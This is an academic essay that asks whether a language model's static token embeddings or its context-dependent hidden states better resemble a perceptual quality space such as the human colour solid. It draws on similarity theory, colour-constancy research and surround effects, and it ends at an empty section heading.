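# Static token embeddings and context-dependent hidden states as quality spaces for language models

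## Quality spaces and the two kinds of embedding in a language model

A quality space is a map of the sensory qualities a perceiver can experience, with similar qualities close together and dissimilar ones far apart. The best-known example is the colour solid, in which orange lies between red and yellow and a long way from blue. Philosophers and psychologists use such maps to identify a quality by its position and neighbours, without having to point at an example. Large language models also turn their inputs into points in a space, and researchers routinely treat nearness in that space as similarity. Static token embeddings give each word or piece of a word a single fixed point, while context-dependent hidden states give it a point that depends on the surrounding text. Which of the two looks more like a quality space depends partly on how far people's colour solid itself stays fixed when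 the surroundings of a colour change.

### Describing a quality by its neighbours

A mental quality is a property of a perceptual state, such as the redness of seeing red, by which a perceiver tells stimuli apart. Mental qualities are often considered impossible to describe. The philosopher Ned Block once answered the question of what they are with Louis Armstrong's line about jazz, that anyone who has to ask will never know. Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, thinks the difficulty comes from describing qualities one at a time. There is little to say about red on its own, but it is closer to orange than to green, becomes pink as it gets paler, and lies between scarlet and crimson. Enough facts of this kind will pick out a single shade, and even someone who has never seen that shade can make some sense of them.

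Lee's *Modeling Mental Qualities* gives the standard formal version of a quality space. It assigns one point to each quality in a domain, such as colour, and uses a measure of distance that puts more similar qualities closer together. Lee would replace the points with regions, because an object at the edge of vision can look red without looking any particular shade of red. The standard version is still the natural one to apply to language models, because their internal states are already points.

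The standard model of colour has three dimensions. Hue runs round in a circle, lightness runs from black at the bottom to white at the top, and saturation runs outward from a central axis of greys. Albert Munsell drew up a famous version in the first decade of the twentieth century. The solid is irregular because the most vivid yellows are light and the most vivid blues are dark. Its modern relative, CIELAB, gives each colour three coordinates, one for lightness and two for the red–green and yellow–blue directions. Its designers wanted equal distances to correspond to equal perceived differences, and they roughly succeeded.

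### Two ways to build the map

One way to build a quality space starts from the just noticeable difference, or JND, the smallest difference between two stimuli that a perceiver can reliably detect. An experimenter could start from any colour, find its just-noticeable neighbours in every direction, then find their neighbours, and continue outward until a further change yields nothing the person can see, which marks an edge of the space. The distance between two colours is the number of JNDs between them. On Rosenthal's account, a person who can tell two stimuli apart must have different qualities when perceiving them, so a full chart of the stimuli a person can discriminate is also a chart of that person's qualities.

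In practice this is very slow work. Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, showed eight people three blob-shaped objects at a time, two of one colour and one slightly different, and asked for the odd one out. Guessing gets a third of such trials right, and the researchers set the threshold at two thirds, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Although they tested only a flat slice of the colour solid, in which all colours are equally luminous, each person completed about 6,000 trials to fit the model and another 6,000 to check it. So many trials were needed because both colours in a comparison can vary in two directions, which makes the problem four-dimensional even within a flat slice. It was manageable only because the researchers assumed that thresholds change smoothly from one colour to the next. Thresholds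 were smallest near the grey of the background and grew with distance from it.

Rosenthal grants that nobody would chart a whole space one JND at a time, and treats the method as an account of what the space is. A quicker method in practice is to ask people how similar things look. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) used ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision, who scored pairs drawn from 93 colours on a scale from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). Averaging the scores for each pair gives a 93-by-93 table of dissimilarities, covering 4,278 distinct pairs.

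Multidimensional scaling turns a table of this sort into a map. It places one point for each item and moves the points until the distances between them match the table as closely as possible. Suppose people rate the difference between red and orange as 2, between red and green as 6, and between orange and green as 5. Three points at the corners of a triangle with sides of 2, 6 and 5 reproduce these ratings exactly. With more colours, two dimensions are soon too few, and the number of dimensions the map needs is a finding about the perceiver.

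The two methods may not give the same distances. One adds up many small discriminations, while the other uses a single judgement about a large difference. Rosenthal distrusts the second because it relies on introspection. A researcher studying a language model faces the same choice between testing which inputs the model treats differently at all and measuring how far apart it places them.

### One colour word on its way through a transformer

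The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Almost all current language models use a type of neural network called a transformer. The sentences "Her hair is red" and "The wine is red" help show what happens inside one. Red hair is usually a coppery orange and red wine is often close to purple, so a human reader takes "red" to mean a rather different colour in each sentence.

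The first step cuts the text into tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that the model processes. Common English words mostly stay whole, but words in other languages are split more often. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. Each word in the two example sentences can be treated as one token. A rarer colour word such as "chartreuse" may be split into several tokens, and then the model's vocabulary has no single entry for it.

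The model then uses the embedding table, a learned matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that fixes a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives 4,096 as a common number of dimensions. In most modern models, as in the account in *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026), these numbers are weights that are trained along with the rest of the network and stay fixed afterward. The model therefore looks up the same vector for "red" in both sentences, whether the word describes hair or wine.

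Some models add a second vector at this point to mark the token's position. "Red" comes fourth in both sentences, so it gets the same position vector in each. Many newer models instead encode position at the next stage.

That stage is attention, and it is where the two sentences part ways. Here is the simplified version from Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the previous year's draft of the textbook. The attention output for the token at position $i$ is a weighted sum of the vectors at that position and all earlier ones:

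$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one, and they are larger for tokens whose vectors score as more relevant to the current one. A real transformer also uses three learned matrices. One turns the vector for "red" into a query, another turns every available token's vector into a key, and the match between query and key sets the weight. The third turns each token's vector into a value, and the layer takes the weighted sum of the values. Several heads do this calculation in parallel, each with its own matrices. For "red", the sum includes "Her", "hair" and "is" in the first sentence and "The", "wine" and "is" in the second, so the layer's outputs differ.

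A feed-forward network then processes the result. It works on each position separately, so whatever the vector for "red" picks up about hair or wine comes in through attention alone. Each layer adds its two contributions to the vector it received, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

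where $h_\ell$ is the token's vector after layer $\ell$, the first $\Delta$ is the attention update and the second is the feed-forward update. The vector $h_\ell$ is the token's hidden state at that layer. After layer one, then, there are two hidden states for "red", each made of the same looked-up vector plus something that depends on the sentence. Layer two starts from these already different vectors, and the vectors for "hair" and "wine" that it draws on have changed in the meantime too. Transformers commonly have anywhere from a dozen to about a hundred layers. At the last one the model uses the hidden state to compute the probabilities for the next token, so there is some reason to expect that states near the top have as much to do with what might follow "red" as with red.

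In a model that reads from left to right, as nearly all chatbots do, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the two texts were "red hair" and "red wine", the hidden states for "red" would be identical at every layer, and only the states for "hair" and "wine" would differ. An experiment on how context shifts a colour word's hidden state in such a model therefore has to put the context before the word.

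Researchers use the word "embedding" for both kinds of vector, calling the looked-up one static and the hidden state contextual. Static vectors are the older idea. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, points out that they force all the senses of an ambiguous word to share one vector, a well-known weakness. By convention, the static vectors count as layer 0. Ethayarajh kept this layer as a baseline for measuring how much later layers change a word, and found that the same word's vectors in different sentences become less similar in higher layers. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, left it out, reasoning that it reflects the identity of words more than their similarity in context.

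The embedding table supplies a finite set of points, one for each token. The hidden states supply a cloud of points for each token at every layer, with one point for every text that could come before the token. These clouds differ from Lee's regions because a region represents the vagueness of one experience, while a cloud collects many exact states. To get one point for each word, researchers have to pick a context or average over several. Schiekiera and colleagues tried both, using the fixed question "What is the meaning of the word" in one condition and the average over 50 sentences from the web in another. Averaging is convenient, but it discards the dependence on context that distinguishes hidden states from static embeddings.

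### Measuring and comparing similarity

A map needs distances, and the usual measure for vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in slightly different directions and have a similarity of 0.96. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

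Cosine similarity can be misleading when vectors share a large common component. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. Adding 10 to every entry gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which have a similarity above 0.99, although the distance between them is unchanged. Hidden states have a similar problem because they cluster around a common direction, so unrelated words can look nearly identical. Schiekiera and colleagues therefore subtract the average vector from every word's vector before comparing any two. Raw cosines between hidden states mean little without some such correction.

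Representational similarity analysis can compare a space of thousands of dimensions with a three-dimensional colour solid because it uses only the distances between items, not their coordinates, which don't correspond across the two spaces. It makes a table of pairwise distances for the same items in each space, then correlates the two tables cell by cell. For example, the invented ratings from before were 2 for red–orange, 5 for orange–green and 6 for red–green. If a model's cosine distances for the same pairs are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, both tables put red and orange closest but order the other two pairs differently. The Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, is then 0.5. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) applies this method to thousands of colour descriptions at every layer, starting from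 layer 0. It uses CIELAB distance, on which about 2.3 units make one JND, as the stand-in for human perception.

Two sets of colour similarities can correlate highly without matching in detail. Kawakita and colleagues gave the March 2023 version of GPT-4 the 93 colours as hexadecimal codes and asked it for the same ratings that people had given. Its ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.77, and plain CIELAB distances correlated with them at 0.71. The researchers then had an algorithm match the colours of one table to those of the other using only the distances, without colour labels. It paired 91.4% of the colours correctly between people and GPT-4, but only 4.3% between people and CIELAB, where chance is about 1.1%. So a correlation around 0.7 is compatible with a match in the broad groupings and almost none in the fine arrangement. GPT-4's ratings are also outputs, so they show that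 something in the model supports a humanlike ordering of colours, but not whether it is the embedding table, the hidden states at some layer, or a calculation on the codes.

### Which structure plays the part

Any collection of vectors yields a table of distances, and some of those tables will resemble the human one for colour. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, makes a similar point about representation. Correspondences between a model's internal states and things in the world are everywhere, and one of them counts as a representation only if the system exploits it in a way that explains its success at some task. The human colour solid counts as a quality space because people tell colours apart by the differences it charts. A structure in a language model would likewise have to chart differences that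 the model uses to tell things apart.

A language model's stimuli are tokens, which are pieces of text such as "red" and "hair". If the model has a quality space of its own, each place in that space belongs to a token, and the colour words need not form the shape of the human colour solid. Loyola and colleagues use CIELAB as a template for comparison, but they don't expect a text-only model to reproduce human vision. Colour words are useful mainly because the human colour space has been so thoroughly mapped.

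Finding a quality space in a model would not show that the model is conscious. On Rosenthal's theory, mental qualities can occur unconsciously, as when people who deny having seen a stimulus still guess its features far better than chance.

The embedding table resembles the colour solid as textbooks draw it, since both give each item one position, whatever surrounds it. Hidden states resemble perceptual states in that they arise while a particular input is being processed, and they also carry information about the context. The question is which of the two, if either, plays the role for tokens that the colour solid plays for colours.

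## Three things "context-invariant" can mean

The textbook colour solid can be called context-invariant because it gives each colour one place, but the term can mean three different things. Suppose a red patch and an orange patch hang side by side, first on a grey wall and then on a green one. First, the red patch might look exactly the same shade on both walls. Second, both patches might look different on the green wall but still differ from each other by the same amount. Third, the patches and the difference between them might change, while the full range of shades a person can see stays the same.

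### Definitions and a toy example

Let $f(s, c)$ be the point that stimulus $s$ reaches in context $c$, and let $d(x, y)$ be the distance between points $x$ and $y$. A space has position invariance if each stimulus lands on the same point in every context. For every stimulus $s$ and any two contexts $c$ and $c'$,

$$f(s, c) = f(s, c')$$

It has distance invariance if the distance between any two stimuli $s$ and $t$ is the same in every context, even if both have moved:

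$$d(f(s, c), f(t, c)) = d(f(s, c'), f(t, c'))$$

For repertoire invariance, collect all the points that any stimulus reaches in context $c$ into a set $R(c)$. That set has to be the same in every context, which also keeps the number of dimensions the same:

$$R(c) = R(c')$$

Position invariance implies both distance invariance and repertoire invariance. If no stimulus moves, the set of points can't change, and neither can the distances, as long as context doesn't change the distance measure $d$. Neither distance invariance nor repertoire invariance implies the other, and neither implies position invariance.

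In this example, three stimuli lie on a line that has no ends, with A at 1, B at 2 and C at 4. They are a sample from a range of stimuli that fills the line. Three changes of context affect them as follows.

| Context | Points for A, B, C | Distances A–B, B–C, A–C | Position invariant? | Distance invariant? | Repertoire invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | | | |
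| Shifts everything by 3 | 4, 5, 7 | 1, 2, 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Doubles the gaps | 1, 3, 7 | 2, 4, 6 | No | No | Yes |
| Adds a dimension | (1, 0), (2, 3), (4, 0) | 3.16, 3.61, 3 | No | No | No |

An experimenter who only compares the table of distances from one context with the table from the other will not notice the shift. Detecting it requires comparing a stimulus in one context with a stimulus in the other. A in the new context sits at 4, where C sat in the old one, so those two should match. This matters for any theory that identifies qualities purely by their relations, because a uniform shift preserves all the relations within each context. Only the match across contexts gives a reason to say that A's quality has changed.

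Unlike this line, the colour solid has ends, such as black and white. If the line ran only from 0 to 10, the shift would move it to run from 3 to 13, and the repertoire would change even though all the distances stayed the same.

Doubling the gaps keeps the distances in the same order and proportion, so representational similarity analysis would give the two tables a perfect correlation. Whether anything important has changed depends on what the unit means. If one unit is one JND, A and B used to be barely distinguishable and now another distinguishable stimulus could fit between them, so the perceiver's discrimination has improved. If the units are cosine distances in a language model, it is much less clear what a uniform doubling would mean.

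In the last row, B has moved off the line. A and C have not moved, but they were the farthest pair and are now the closest, and B no longer lies between them. The three stimuli cannot fit on any line, because the largest distance would have to equal the sum of the other two.

Human colour has something like a context-dependent repertoire. Clark (2000), in *A Theory of Sentience*, points out that brown is missing from the space that experimenters get by showing coloured lights in isolation, because a thing looks brown only against a bright surround. Clark adds that gloss, translucency, shadows and mist need dimensions beyond the usual three. But those extra dimensions mostly come from adding new kinds of stimulus, whereas repertoire invariance compares the same stimuli across contexts.

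Clark also separates position from repertoire, using people in place of contexts. When an experimenter asks people with normal colour vision to pick the chip that is pure green, neither yellowish nor bluish, each person reliably picks the same chip every time, but different people pick different chips. So no single chip looks pure green to everyone, although for each person some chip does. With contexts in place of people, position invariance requires the same stimulus to land at a given point in every context, while repertoire invariance requires only that some stimulus, possibly a different one each time, lands there in every context.

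For a token embedding table, $f(s, c)$ is just the row for token $s$. The context doesn't enter into the calculation, so position invariance holds by construction, and distance and repertoire invariance follow for any fixed measure of distance. This invariance is rather trivial, since any lookup table has it. The stimulus here is also a token, not a word. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for "Red" and "red", so a word's point can change when the word moves to the start of a sentence, even though every row stays the same.

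The table also doesn't determine which distance measure to use. According to *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026), the measure researchers choose is not guaranteed in advance to correspond to psychologically meaningful structure.

### What counts as a context

Even the simplest colour judgement, that two stimuli match, involves eight terms by Clark's count. Stimulus *x* matches stimulus *y* for a given observer, in a given state of adaptation, under a given illumination, with a given surround, at a given viewing angle and a given apparent size. Illumination, surround, angle and size are circumstances of the stimulus, while the observer and the state of adaptation concern the perceiver. After adaptation to a flood of red light, for example, a physically unchanged patch looks greenish.

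Clark's list omits another kind of context, namely the question the experimenter asks and the other items available when the person answers. Judging which of three patches is most like a fourth is a different situation from comparing two patches alone, even if the lighting, the wall and the state of the person's eyes are identical.

In a laboratory, these kinds of context are fairly easy to vary separately, but a language model receives them all as text. With the weights fixed, nothing carries over from earlier tokens except what the model has computed from them, so a token's surroundings and the state of the perceiver are much the same thing. A prompt that starts with "Compare these words by colour" can alter the hidden states of the words after it through the same attention mechanism as "The wine is". Changing a model's instructions therefore changes the token's surroundings, whereas an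 experimenter can give a person new instructions and hope that the patch still looks the same.

### Goodman's case against similarity

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that whether two things are similar has no definite answer unless we say in what respect. If sharing one property is enough, everything is similar to everything, because any two things share some property. If similarity requires sharing every property, nothing is similar to anything else, because no two things have all their properties in common.

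Counting shared properties gives every pair of things the same score if a property is a class of things, as Goodman treats it. In a world that contains only A, B and C, the classes that include both A and B are {A, B} and {A, B, C}, so A and B share two properties. The other two pairs also share two each. In a world of $n$ things, each of the $n - 2$ things outside a pair can be in or out of a class that includes the pair, so every pair shares $2^{n-2}$ properties.

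Some properties therefore have to count for more than others, and which ones do depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport check-in, a bystander may group the bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination. Similarly, suppose one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water with a drop of red dye. The first two look most alike because both liquids are colourless, but a thirsty person would group the two glasses of water together.

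One way to repair a similarity claim is to say in what respect things are similar, as in "similar in colour". Goodman replies that this makes "similar" redundant, because saying that two bags are similar in being red amounts to saying that both are red. His argument works for shared properties but not for nearness. Scarlet is close to crimson in hue without having the same hue, and a quality space represents this kind of nearness.

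Goodman first questions whether even pitch has a single ordering, since middle C might be more like high C than like the D next to it. He then grants that if many laboratory methods produce closely matching maps of hues or pitches, nearness on those maps "has good title to be taken as a standard measure of similarity". So Goodman, a harsh critic of similarity, makes an exception for something very like the colour solid. He limits the exception to the general conditions of the experiments, and he thinks the measure is more created than discovered in the laboratory. On this view, the colour solid could be a legitimate measure of similarity and still look fixed because experimenters agreed on a grey background.

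### Changing the options changes the answer

In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) measured how similarity judgments depend on context. He asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When another group saw Norway instead of Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. A similar experiment used drawings of faces, with a neutral face as the target. The frowning face got 44% of the choices when the other two options were smiling, and 12% when another frowning face replaced one of the smiling ones.

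On Tversky's explanation, people sort the items into groups and give more weight to the features that do the sorting. Poland pairs off with Hungary and leaves Austria with Sweden, while Norway pairs off with Sweden and leaves Austria with Hungary. Tversky's model has no space in it at all. It represents two objects $a$ and $b$ as sets of features $A$ and $B$, and their similarity is

$$S(a, b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

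Here $f$ measures how much a set of features stands out, $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights, and the three terms cover the features the objects share, those only $a$ has and those only $b$ has. Context works by changing $f$. For example, the feature "real" doesn't distinguish one actual animal from another, but it starts to matter when the list also includes a mermaid.

The Austria example is unusually strong. Across 20 such sets of countries, the average shift was only 9 percentage points. *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle* (Evers and Lakens, 2014) tested a more mundane explanation. Suppose half of people think a neutral face is most like a frown and half think it is most like a smile. When there are two frowning faces, the people who think it is most like a frown split their votes between them, so each frowning face gets fewer votes even though nobody's sense of similarity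 has changed.

Tversky's percentages show how far vote-splitting could go. If everyone who picked Poland would otherwise have picked Hungary, and everyone who picked Norway would otherwise have picked Sweden, the Hungary camp would be 51% of the first group and 60% of the second. With 35 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be chance. The same calculation for the faces gives a smiling camp of 56% in one group and 80% in the other, which is harder to explain away.

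Evers and Lakens ran both experiments twice with larger samples, and also asked people to rank all the options, which removes vote-splitting. Across the four studies, the choice effect came back but was much smaller than Tversky's. The combined effect in the rankings was small (0.09 standard deviations) and statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, one of the four studies, an online version of the faces experiment, showed a shift of 17.5 points in the rankings. Tversky had also reported that ranking made no difference to the results.

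Vote-splitting can't explain another of Tversky's results, because people rated pairs instead of choosing between them. Pairs of neighbouring countries got higher similarity ratings on average when the list mixed European and American pairs than when all the pairs came from one continent. The effect was only just statistically significant. Overall, the evidence that the other options change similarity itself, and not just the choice, seems real but weaker than the fame of the Austria example suggests.

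### Does the space change, or only the judgement?

Even if an effect of this kind were robust, we would not know what had moved. In *Context effects in similarity judgments*, Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues avoided Goodman's problem by using stimuli that differ in only one respect. Their 210 participants saw a target spiral and had to pick the most similar of three others. Two were perceptually the same distance from the target, one larger and one smaller, and the third was a distractor on one side or the other. When the distractor competed with the option on its own side, participants chose that option less often. When the distractor was clearly a worse match than that option, they chose the option more often.

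Since the spirals varied only in size, the distractor can't have worked by making people compare them in a different respect. Yearsley and colleagues model both effects as changes in similarity, but they note that the same two patterns appear when people choose between consumer goods, where nobody supposes that the extra product alters how the others look. I think this resemblance suggests that the effects come from the process of choosing, though a choice task can't settle the question.

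Similarity scores can also vary with the comparison set when the vectors themselves are fixed, as they are in the embedding table. Subtracting the average vector, as Schiekiera and colleagues do, makes each cosine depend on which other words are in the set. If the set contains only (11, 10) and (10, 11), the average is (10.5, 10.5), and after subtraction the two vectors point in opposite directions, with a similarity of −1. Adding a third vector at (0, 0) changes the average to (7, 7). The original two rows of the table are unchanged, but subtraction now gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), with a similarity of 0.96.

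Something similar may hold for people. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites a 1986 result by the psychologist Robert Nosofsky, in which a single geometric space fitted human judgements very well once each context could rescale its dimensions. In that case the points keep their positions and context changes the distance measure $d$. Whether the quality space has changed then depends on whether the rescaled distances are part of the space or only part of how people use it in a particular task.

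Davies (2014), in *The inscrutability of colour similarity*, discusses the same issue in a debate about what colours are. Some philosophers identify colours with the ways surfaces reflect light. Their critics object that blue is more similar to purple than to green, but the reflectances of blue, purple and green things don't seem to be related in that way. Davies considers the reply that "similar" changes meaning partway through this objection. A mouse can be big for a mouse but not big for an animal, and this doesn't show that the mouse isn't an animal. Likewise, blue might be closer to purple than to green by everyday standards but not by the standards of optics.

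Davies finds this reply inconclusive because the critic can stipulate a single meaning. Let X be whatever relation a particular speaker picks out, on a particular occasion, by saying that blue is more similar to purple than to green. The critic can then ask whether the reflectances stand in X. A quality-space theorist can likewise specify which relation the space represents, so that the shifting meaning of "similar" doesn't threaten the space. But fixing the relation doesn't fix which stimuli stand in it, since two patches could stand in X on a grey wall but not on a green one.

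Discrimination is the most promising candidate for X, and it is the one Rosenthal uses. In Hong and colleagues' odd-one-out task, any visible difference was enough to find the right answer, so nobody had to decide which respect mattered. In the trio "apple, orange, android", an example from *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), the odd one out depends on the topic. It is android if the topic is fruit, and orange if the topic is operating systems. Goodman's pilot and passenger will disagree about which bags are most alike, but if both are looking for any difference at all, they have no such reason to disagree about whether two bags can be told apart.

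This removes most of the problems caused by instructions and comparison sets, but not those caused by surrounds, lighting or adaptation, which affect whether two stimuli match. If the region of fine discrimination around the background grey moves when the background changes, the number of JNDs between two patches will change too, and distance invariance will fail even though the space wasn't built from similarity judgments.

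## How far human colour is context-invariant

A small grey square looks slightly green on a red page and slightly blue on a yellow one. The square reflects the same light both times, so the same stimulus occupies two points in the colour solid, which violates position invariance. This shift in a patch's perceived colour away from the colour of its surround is called simultaneous contrast. Researchers agree that it happens, but disagree about how large it is in ordinary scenes and whether people can see some colours only against certain surrounds.

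### Patches, surfaces and changing light

In other circumstances, colours look much the same despite changes in lighting. Olkkonen and Ekroll (2016), in *Color Constancy and Contextual Effects on Color Appearance*, give the example of carrying a cup out to the patio. The cup reflects quite different light outdoors, but its colour doesn't seem to change. Vision scientists call this colour constancy.

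Colour constancy counts as position invariance if the stimulus is a surface and the lighting is its context, since a cup then stays at one point in the quality space as the lighting changes. If the stimulus is instead the light that reaches the eye, constancy is a failure of invariance. For example, a white sheet in bluish shade and a pale blue sheet in sunlight can send the eye the same light, so a viewer who sees one as white and the other as blue has put one stimulus at two points in the quality space. No visual system could be position invariant in both senses when lighting varies. Most experiments on simultaneous contrast treat the light as the stimulus, while most experiments on constancy use the surface.

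The eye receives only light, so information about the lighting has to come from the rest of the scene. In the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz explained simultaneous contrast as a by-product of inferring the lighting this way. When the surroundings are red, we infer that the lighting is red, and a surface that reflects grey light under a red lamp must be greenish. His rival Ewald Hering thought that neighbouring receptors in the retina inhibit one another. Both believed that constancy and contrast had a single cause, and according to Olkkonen and Ekroll most current theories still assume so.

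Constancy is only partial, and it varies greatly with the task. Olkkonen and Ekroll describe an experiment by Radonjić and colleagues in which people picked out matching objects under different simulated lights. They did very well with realistic three-dimensional scenes and poorly with simple flat ones. Allred and Brainard (2009) had observers match the lightness of surfaces at two places in a scene, varying the slant of one surface and the reflectance of its immediate surround. When contrast with the surround was a reliable guide to the surface's reflectance, all the observers showed approximate constancy. When it was unreliable, their matches fell between constancy and matching the contrast alone.

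Colour names are steadier than exact shades when the lighting changes. In a study of Munsell chips by Olkkonen and colleagues, one person's names for the chips under different lights agreed about as well as different people's names under the same light. The most stable parts of each category seem to be the focal colours, the best examples of each colour name, as *Invariant categorical color regions across illuminant change coincide with focal colors* (2023) found. But "red" covers many JNDs, so a chip's appearance can change a lot while people still call it red.

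No visual system can achieve perfect colour constancy, because two surfaces can match under one light and differ under another. A jacket and trousers may match in the shop but not outdoors. At least one of them must then have moved in the colour solid, and the distance between them has gone from zero to something visible, so neither position nor distance is invariant. *Rethinking Colour Constancy* (2015) describes matches between differently lit surfaces with a separate map for each light.

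### Standard conditions and appearance models

A colour atlas avoids these problems by fixing the context. The reference measurements for the Munsell system assume a standard daylight and a neutral background. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE), which publishes CIELAB, sets more detailed reference conditions for its colour-difference formulas: daylight at 1,000 lux, a uniform mid-grey background and two samples that touch along an edge, each covering more than four degrees of the visual field (about 4 cm at a distance of 60 cm). These conditions are needed because context affects how colours look. An atlas records where each stimulus lands in one context, so it can't show whether the stimulus would land there in another.

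CIELAB itself makes one allowance for context. Its lightness coordinate uses the ratio between the patch's luminance $Y$ and the luminance $Y_n$ of a reference white:

$$L^* = 116\,(Y/Y_n)^{1/3} - 16$$

A patch at 20 units beside a white at 100 has a lightness of about 52. Halving the illumination reduces these values to 10 and 50, but the lightness is still 52. The formula therefore gives exactly the same lightness however bright the light is. It does not account for the background.

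A colour appearance model treats context as an input. CIECAM16, the CIE's current model, takes the measured colour of a patch along with the colour of the reference white, the luminance to which the viewer has adapted, the relative luminance of the background, and whether the room beyond is average, dim or dark. It converts the measured colour into three signals resembling those of the eye's cone cells, rescales them by the white to discount the lighting, compresses them, and combines them into red–green, yellow–blue and light–dark signals. From these it calculates hue, lightness, saturation and several related quantities.

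The discounting is deliberately incomplete. A number $D$ sets how far the model removes the colour of the light, with 1 meaning completely:

$$D = F\left(1 - \frac{1}{3.6}\,e^{-(L_A + 42)/92}\right)$$

Here $L_A$ is the adapting luminance, and $F$ is 1 in an average room and 0.8 in a dark one. In an average room, $D$ ranges from about 0.82 in very dim light to almost 1 in bright light.

The background enters through the lightness formula:

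$$J = 100\left(\frac{A}{A_w}\right)^{c\,(1.48 + \sqrt{Y_b/Y_w})}$$

$A$ and $A_w$ are the light–dark signals for the patch and the white, $c$ is 0.69 in an average room, and $Y_b/Y_w$ is the luminance of the background as a fraction of the white's. A patch with half the white's signal has a lightness of 44 on a background with 5% of the white's luminance, 40 on one with 20%, and 32 on one with 80%. So the model reproduces simultaneous contrast for lightness. It can't reproduce the grey square on the red page, because it takes the background's luminance as input but not its colour.

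The model's outputs still form a three-dimensional space in which each position has a fixed meaning, but context changes which position a stimulus maps to. On this view, position invariance fails, while the set of available colours stays roughly the same. The experiments below cast some doubt on both claims.

### One law for thresholds and appearance

If surrounds shift colours, they might shift them all by the same amount, which would leave the distances between them unchanged. Vattuone, Wachtler and Samengo (2021), in *Perceptual spaces and their symmetries*, tested this on seven people with normal colour vision. Each trial showed four small patches around a fixation point for 150 milliseconds, and the person had to find the one that differed from the other three. As in Hong and colleagues' task, the threshold was halfway between chance and a perfect score, here 62.5% correct. All the colours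 were equally luminous and varied along either a roughly blue–yellow axis or a red–green one.

The researchers first measured discrimination thresholds with the surround the same colour as the three identical patches. Because sensitivity differed by up to a factor of three between people, they rescaled the colour axes separately for each observer so that every threshold had the same length. They then repeated the task with surrounds that differed from the patches. Thresholds were lowest when the surround matched the patches and rose as its colour moved away from theirs, so a pair of colours that someone can just tell apart on one background may be indistinguishable on another.

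The increase in thresholds looks irregular in ordinary coordinates, because its slope depends on the colour axis and on which side of the surround the patch lies. On each observer's own ruler the irregularities mostly disappeared, and thresholds depended only on the distance between patch and surround. By the usual measure of misfit, a straight line fitted the results more than three times better than in the ordinary coordinates. This fit is more impressive because the researchers had made the ruler entirely from the matching-surround trials. Tuning the coordinates to the new data improved the fit by only 6%.

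In another experiment the patches sat on two different surrounds. The person saw a target on one side of the screen and two candidates on the other, and chose the candidate that looked more like the target. Each answer halved the gap between the candidates, and after six trials they had closed in on a match. On each observer's ruler, a patch at $x$ on a surround at $b$ looked like a uniform field of colour at

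$$x + \kappa\,\text{sign}(x-b)\left(1 - e^{-|x-b|/\lambda}\right)$$

The surround shifts the patch's perceived colour directly away from the surround's own colour. The shift is zero when the two colours match, grows with the distance between them and levels off at $\kappa$, with $\lambda$ setting how quickly it levels off. Both parameters vary from person to person, but one pair of values was enough for each person across all the surrounds and both colour axes.

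The same formula covers thresholds. Where the push is growing quickly, a small difference between patches turns into a larger perceived one and becomes easier to detect. If $d$ is the distance from the surround, the threshold at $d$ relative to the threshold at the surround is

$$\frac{1 + \kappa/\lambda}{1 + (\kappa/\lambda)\,e^{-d/\lambda}}$$

With invented values of $\kappa = \lambda = 5$, thresholds far from the surround would be twice those next to it. If two patches are at 10 and 14 on the ruler, a surround at 12 pushes them in opposite directions, so that they look like colours at 8.4 and 15.6, a gap of 7.2. A surround at 0 pushes both the same way, to 14.3 and 18.7, a gap of only 4.4. Distance invariance fails badly for pairs near the surround. When both patches are on the same side and far from the surround, both pushes are close to $\kappa$ and the distance hardly changes.

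The levelling-off is partly an assumption. Over the range that the monitor could display, thresholds rose almost linearly, and a curve that levels off fitted only slightly better. Vattuone and colleagues preferred the curve because a straight line has absurd consequences at long range, such as a green patch on a red surround looking redder than the surround. The law also can't hold near the most vivid colours, since the push would carry them outside the colour solid. It covers only uniform surrounds. Striped surrounds can have the opposite effect, assimilation, in which a patch takes on some of the colour around it. *Chromatic Induction in Migraine* (2021) reports both contrast with uniform surrounds and assimilation with striped ones.

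### Perceived midpoints under nine lights

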